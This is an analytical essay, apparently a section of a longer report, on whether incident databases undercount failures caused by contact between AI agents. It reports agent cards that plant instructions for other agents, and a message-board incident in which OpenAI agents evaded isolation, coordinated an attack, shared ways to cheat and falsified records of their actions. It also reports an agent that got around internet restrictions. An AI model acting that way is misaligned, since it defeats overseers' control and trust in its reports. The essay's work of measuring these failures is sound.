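If failures are common and easy to see but contact is rare, reports of failures should rise in step with contact. Code review is a good place to check this, because cross-product cases there rose about 450-fold, from 57 in the first quarter of 2025 to 25,492 in the third.

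At the start of 2025, the absence of public reports of serious failures was almost no evidence that such reports were rare. With only 57 cases, there was about a 5% chance of seeing no reports even if one in twenty cases led to one. By the third quarter, an absence of reports would have put the rate of reported failures below about 0.012%. A rate of one in 1,000 should have produced about 25 reports from that quarter alone.

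Nobody has published a quarterly count of failures in AI-reviewed code to compare with these figures. The nearest series, from *The CASE Framework*, covers agent failures of all kinds. *The CASE Framework* dates five of its incidents to 2023, nine to 2024, 37 to 2025 and 11 to the first seven months of 2026. Reports roughly quadrupled between 2024 and 2025. The paper describes the record as "accelerating", but the monthly rate in 2026 was only about half that of 2025, perhaps because recent incidents take time to reach databases.

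Only seven of the 62 incidents are in the class that includes instructions relayed between agents. That class also includes backlogs of requests for remote confirmation, which needn't involve a second AI, so probably fewer than seven were AI-to-AI failures. Even seven would be far from a several-hundredfold rise. This counts somewhat against the idea that lack of contact alone explains the lack of reported failures in code review. The evidence is weak because a bug that two AI systems missed could easily be recorded as an ordinary software fault.

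The test also can't distinguish safe contact from unseen failures, since both would produce few reports however much exposure grows. Telling them apart requires looking for failures directly instead of waiting for reports. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb suggest linking AI reviews to later events such as failed tests and reverted changes. They also propose inserting known defects into realistic pull requests and counting how many each pairing of models misses. Either method would avoid most of the stages at which reports are lost.

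Reports can also rise without any increase in failures. Developers disclosed eight of Bouke's 22 incidents in September 2026, but those eight happened between October 2025 and July 2026. A chart by disclosure date would wrongly show a burst of failures in September. Any comparison with exposure should therefore use the date of each incident and allow several months for late disclosures.

### What incident databases record

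The two best-known public sources are the AI Incident Database, which groups news and other public reports into incidents, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which mostly gathers news automatically. Kumar and colleagues checked each source's documented fields for "agent mechanism", meaning how an agent's role, tools and permissions contributed to an event. They found that neither source has a required field for whether two AI systems interacted.

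| Source | What an entry is | How it covers agent mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | An incident linked to public reports | Optional labels for autonomy and causes |
| OECD monitor | An incident or hazard from grouped news stories | Not explicit |
| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy from public sources | Not explicit |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | An AI Incident Database entry with new labels | Not explicit |
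| Agent Incident Registry | A disclosed event, campaign or vulnerability | Required, with codes for multi-agent systems and messages between agents |

An entry may still mention a second AI in its text. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists incidents implicating such systems. One is an espionage campaign whose operators reportedly used Claude Code to automate most of their intrusions into roughly 30 targets. The label identifies the attackers' AI but doesn't record whether an AI at any target responded, so counting the page's entries would not show how many incidents involved AIs on both sides.

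The MIT tracker comes closer, because the taxonomy it applies to these incidents has a category called "multi-agent risks". MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that the overwhelming majority of incidents in the broader domain containing this category are classed as a lack of capability or robustness, so at most a small share can be classed as multi-agent. But language models assign the categories, as MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains. If a news report mentions only that an agent gave a wrong price, a model has no basis for classing the incident as multi-agent, even if another agent supplied the price.

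Keyword searches have the same weakness. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) searched 3,754 records, 1,505 from the AI Incident Database and 2,249 from AIAAIC. Because titles often don't name an agent, it used three search routes, including lookups of incidents involving 98 agent products and title searches for "agent" and "bot". These returned 979 records, and removing duplicates and unsuitable cases left 695.

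Those 695 incidents are the best available starting point for counting AI-to-AI failures, but the total is not itself such a count. The study classifies breakdowns between agents and the people who use or encounter them, which didn't require recording whether another AI was involved. At ten minutes per incident, one person could check all 695 in about 116 hours, but would still miss any incident whose public reports didn't mention the second system.

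Bouke's audit does record whether several agents took part. He searched research papers, publications by developers and safety institutes, the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor, and stopped after two rounds of queries found nothing new. Seven of the 22 incidents he found involved several agents, and all seven happened in evaluations, internal tests or training. The only incident in ordinary deployment, the deletion of a company's live database, involved a single agent.

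This doesn't show that agents in deployment rarely cause one another to fail. Bouke's search terms covered subjects such as loss of control and unauthorised action, and he required an official primary source. If a supplier's agent misquoted a price to a buyer's agent, it would have stayed within its permitted scope, so the error wouldn't have qualified.

The Agent Incident Registry has the most suitable codes, although they don't fit every case either. Its code for insecure communication between agents applies only when someone has forged, intercepted or altered a message, or done something similar. An honest mistake that one agent passes to another belongs elsewhere, perhaps under cascading failures. The registry also gives a whole campaign one record, so an incident with 1,200 agents could count the same as one with two.

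The registry's totals depend heavily on who chooses to publish. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, a single security research site first reported 75. None of those 75 involved realised harm, meaning actual consequences for a real person or organisation. Removing them would raise the share of records with realised harm from 24% to 31%, without any change in the agents themselves. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates.

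### What researchers have observed directly

Researchers can look for attempted manipulation in agent cards without waiting for someone to report it. Two annotators read the 310 cards from the November scan and judged 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues give the example of a cryptocurrency analysis agent called Einstein, whose card includes ordinary marketing and an instruction to other agents to make it their top recommendation.

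The annotators first labeled the cards separately and agreed on 300 of 310 (96.8%). Because most cards are benign, two people assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 84%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, was 0.80, which is still strong. All ten disagreements were about whether a card was benign or suspicious, and the annotators settled them by discussion.

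These labels describe attempts, not harm, since a card's text can't show whether any agent read the malicious one, let alone obeyed it.

If a language model had done the labelling, the number of suspected attacks would have depended on the model. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues tested nine models on the same cards, 28 of which had been labelled suspicious or malicious. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also 129 benign cards, for a total of 157. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite flagged 23 of the 28 and two benign cards, for a total of 25. A monitoring company could therefore report that 8% of public cards were suspect if it used Gemini, or 51% if it used Claude.

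The Hugging Face incident is evidence of heavy contact that ended in harm. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack.

The agents also acted on what they read. One coordinating agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed parts of them on. METR looked at a random sample of 30 agents and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Together, the agents reached some milestones that they couldn't have reached alone.

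None of the public counts would have included this contact, because the agents weren't browsing shops, publishing agent cards or reviewing one another's pull requests. In all seven of Bouke's multi-agent incidents, the agents communicated through channels that nobody had intended for that purpose. Even a complete log of A2A calls would have omitted these exchanges, so low protocol use doesn't mean that agents have little contact.

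But the incident can't be used to estimate contact elsewhere, because all the agents belonged to one developer and their tasks were unusual. Bouke calculates that tasks no model had solved were about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as the other tasks. Agents doing routine work that they can finish have much less reason to look for help. The board shows that a lot of contact can arise without anyone planning it, but not that this is common.

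The case also shows how much effort it can take to notice such failures. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, but their data missed a small part of the agents' communication. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully falsified part of the record of its own actions. An ordinary company whose agents misled each other would probably not have such transcripts or investigators to examine them.

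In a smaller incident in September 2026, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. This was an AI-to-AI interaction if the agent used the answer, and a cross-vendor one if another company ran the chatbot. To the chatbot's operator, the query may have looked like any other user's question. The exchange became public because OpenAI was monitoring the agent and chose to disclose what it found.

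Clear evidence of cross-vendor failures in ordinary deployment is much harder to find. Bouke's audit includes no such case. The relayed instruction in *The CASE Framework* may be one. However, 26 of that paper's 62 incidents came from companies' own reviews and researchers' disclosures, and a disclosure may describe a weakness that never hurt anyone. In the Agent Incident Registry, only five of the 285 records from research demonstrations and responsible disclosures involved realised harm.

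The boot purchase from the start of this account suggests why everyday failures would be missing from incident databases. If the shop's chatbot had been wrong and the boots ran large, the customer would probably blame the shop's sizing and send them back, and the shop would record a return. Neither would think of it as an AI incident, and no newspaper would cover it. The absence of such cases from databases is therefore very weak evidence that they are rare.

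The lack of reported failures is better evidence about disasters than about ordinary losses. If two companies' agents had emptied a bank's accounts or shut down a port, people would have noticed, and journalists would probably have written about it. The first reports might still have blamed a software error or a single company's agent. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that contact between different vendors' agents hasn't yet caused many disasters on that scale, but not that it seldom causes ordinary losses.

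### Whether risk grows faster than the number of agents

Having few reported failures so far would be a poor guide to the future if risk grew faster than the number of agents. One argument that it does is that each possible pair of agents might fail in its own way. N agents form N × (N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten agents, 4,950 for 100 and 499,500 for 1,000, so ten times as many agents means roughly a hundred times as many pairs.

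One reply is that most pairs of agents never meet. If each agent deals with about five others, 1,000 agents have about 2,500 working relationships and 10,000 agents have about 25,000, so contact grows only in proportion to the number of agents. Evidence from Moltbook supports this. The 78,280 agent profiles in Shekkizhar and Earle's data could have formed about 3.1 billion pairs. Even if each of the 3.5 million comments had connected a new pair, they would have connected only about 0.1% of those pairs.

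If each agent's own risk stays the same, the chance that at least one agent fails also can't grow faster than the number of agents. Bouke gives limits for this chance. If each of 100 agents has a 0.1% chance of exceeding its permitted scope, the chance that at least one does so is 9.5% if they fail independently. It could be as low as 0.1% if they only fail all together, or as high as 10% if no two ever fail at once.

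But contact may change each agent's risk, as it seems to have done at OpenAI, where agents shared ways to cheat and recruited others to help. Bouke suggests comparing groups of agents that can share what they find with groups that can't, giving both the same total number of attempts. If the sharing groups fail more often, the extra failures measure what contact adds.

Losses can also grow faster than the number of agents when the agents exchange no messages. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven small language models compete for a limited resource, such as charging points for electric cars. Each agent saw only how many had tried to use the resource in recent rounds before deciding whether to try.

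The danger in this game comes from swings in total demand, measured by the variance. The variance grows in proportion to the number of agents when they decide independently, but with the square of that number when they all move together, so seven agents in lockstep have seven times the variance of seven independent ones. In one version of the game, agents could also sense one another's groupings, and they usually split into two opposed groups of three and one agent on its own. By Johnson's measure, this reduced the maximum variance from 7² = 49 to 3² + 3² + 1² = 19.

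This was a laboratory game with models far smaller than those in commercial agents, so it can't show how often real agents crowd a resource. But it demonstrates that a count of messages or pairs could miss this kind of failure. For example, thousands of shopping agents running on the same model could overwhelm a shop by all responding to the same price cut, without contacting each other.

The number of partners per agent is as important as the number of agents, and it can change suddenly. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board could have formed 719,400 pairs, and 70,000 private messages would have connected at most a tenth of those pairs. But on a shared board, every agent could read every post, so a single message could reach more than a thousand agents.
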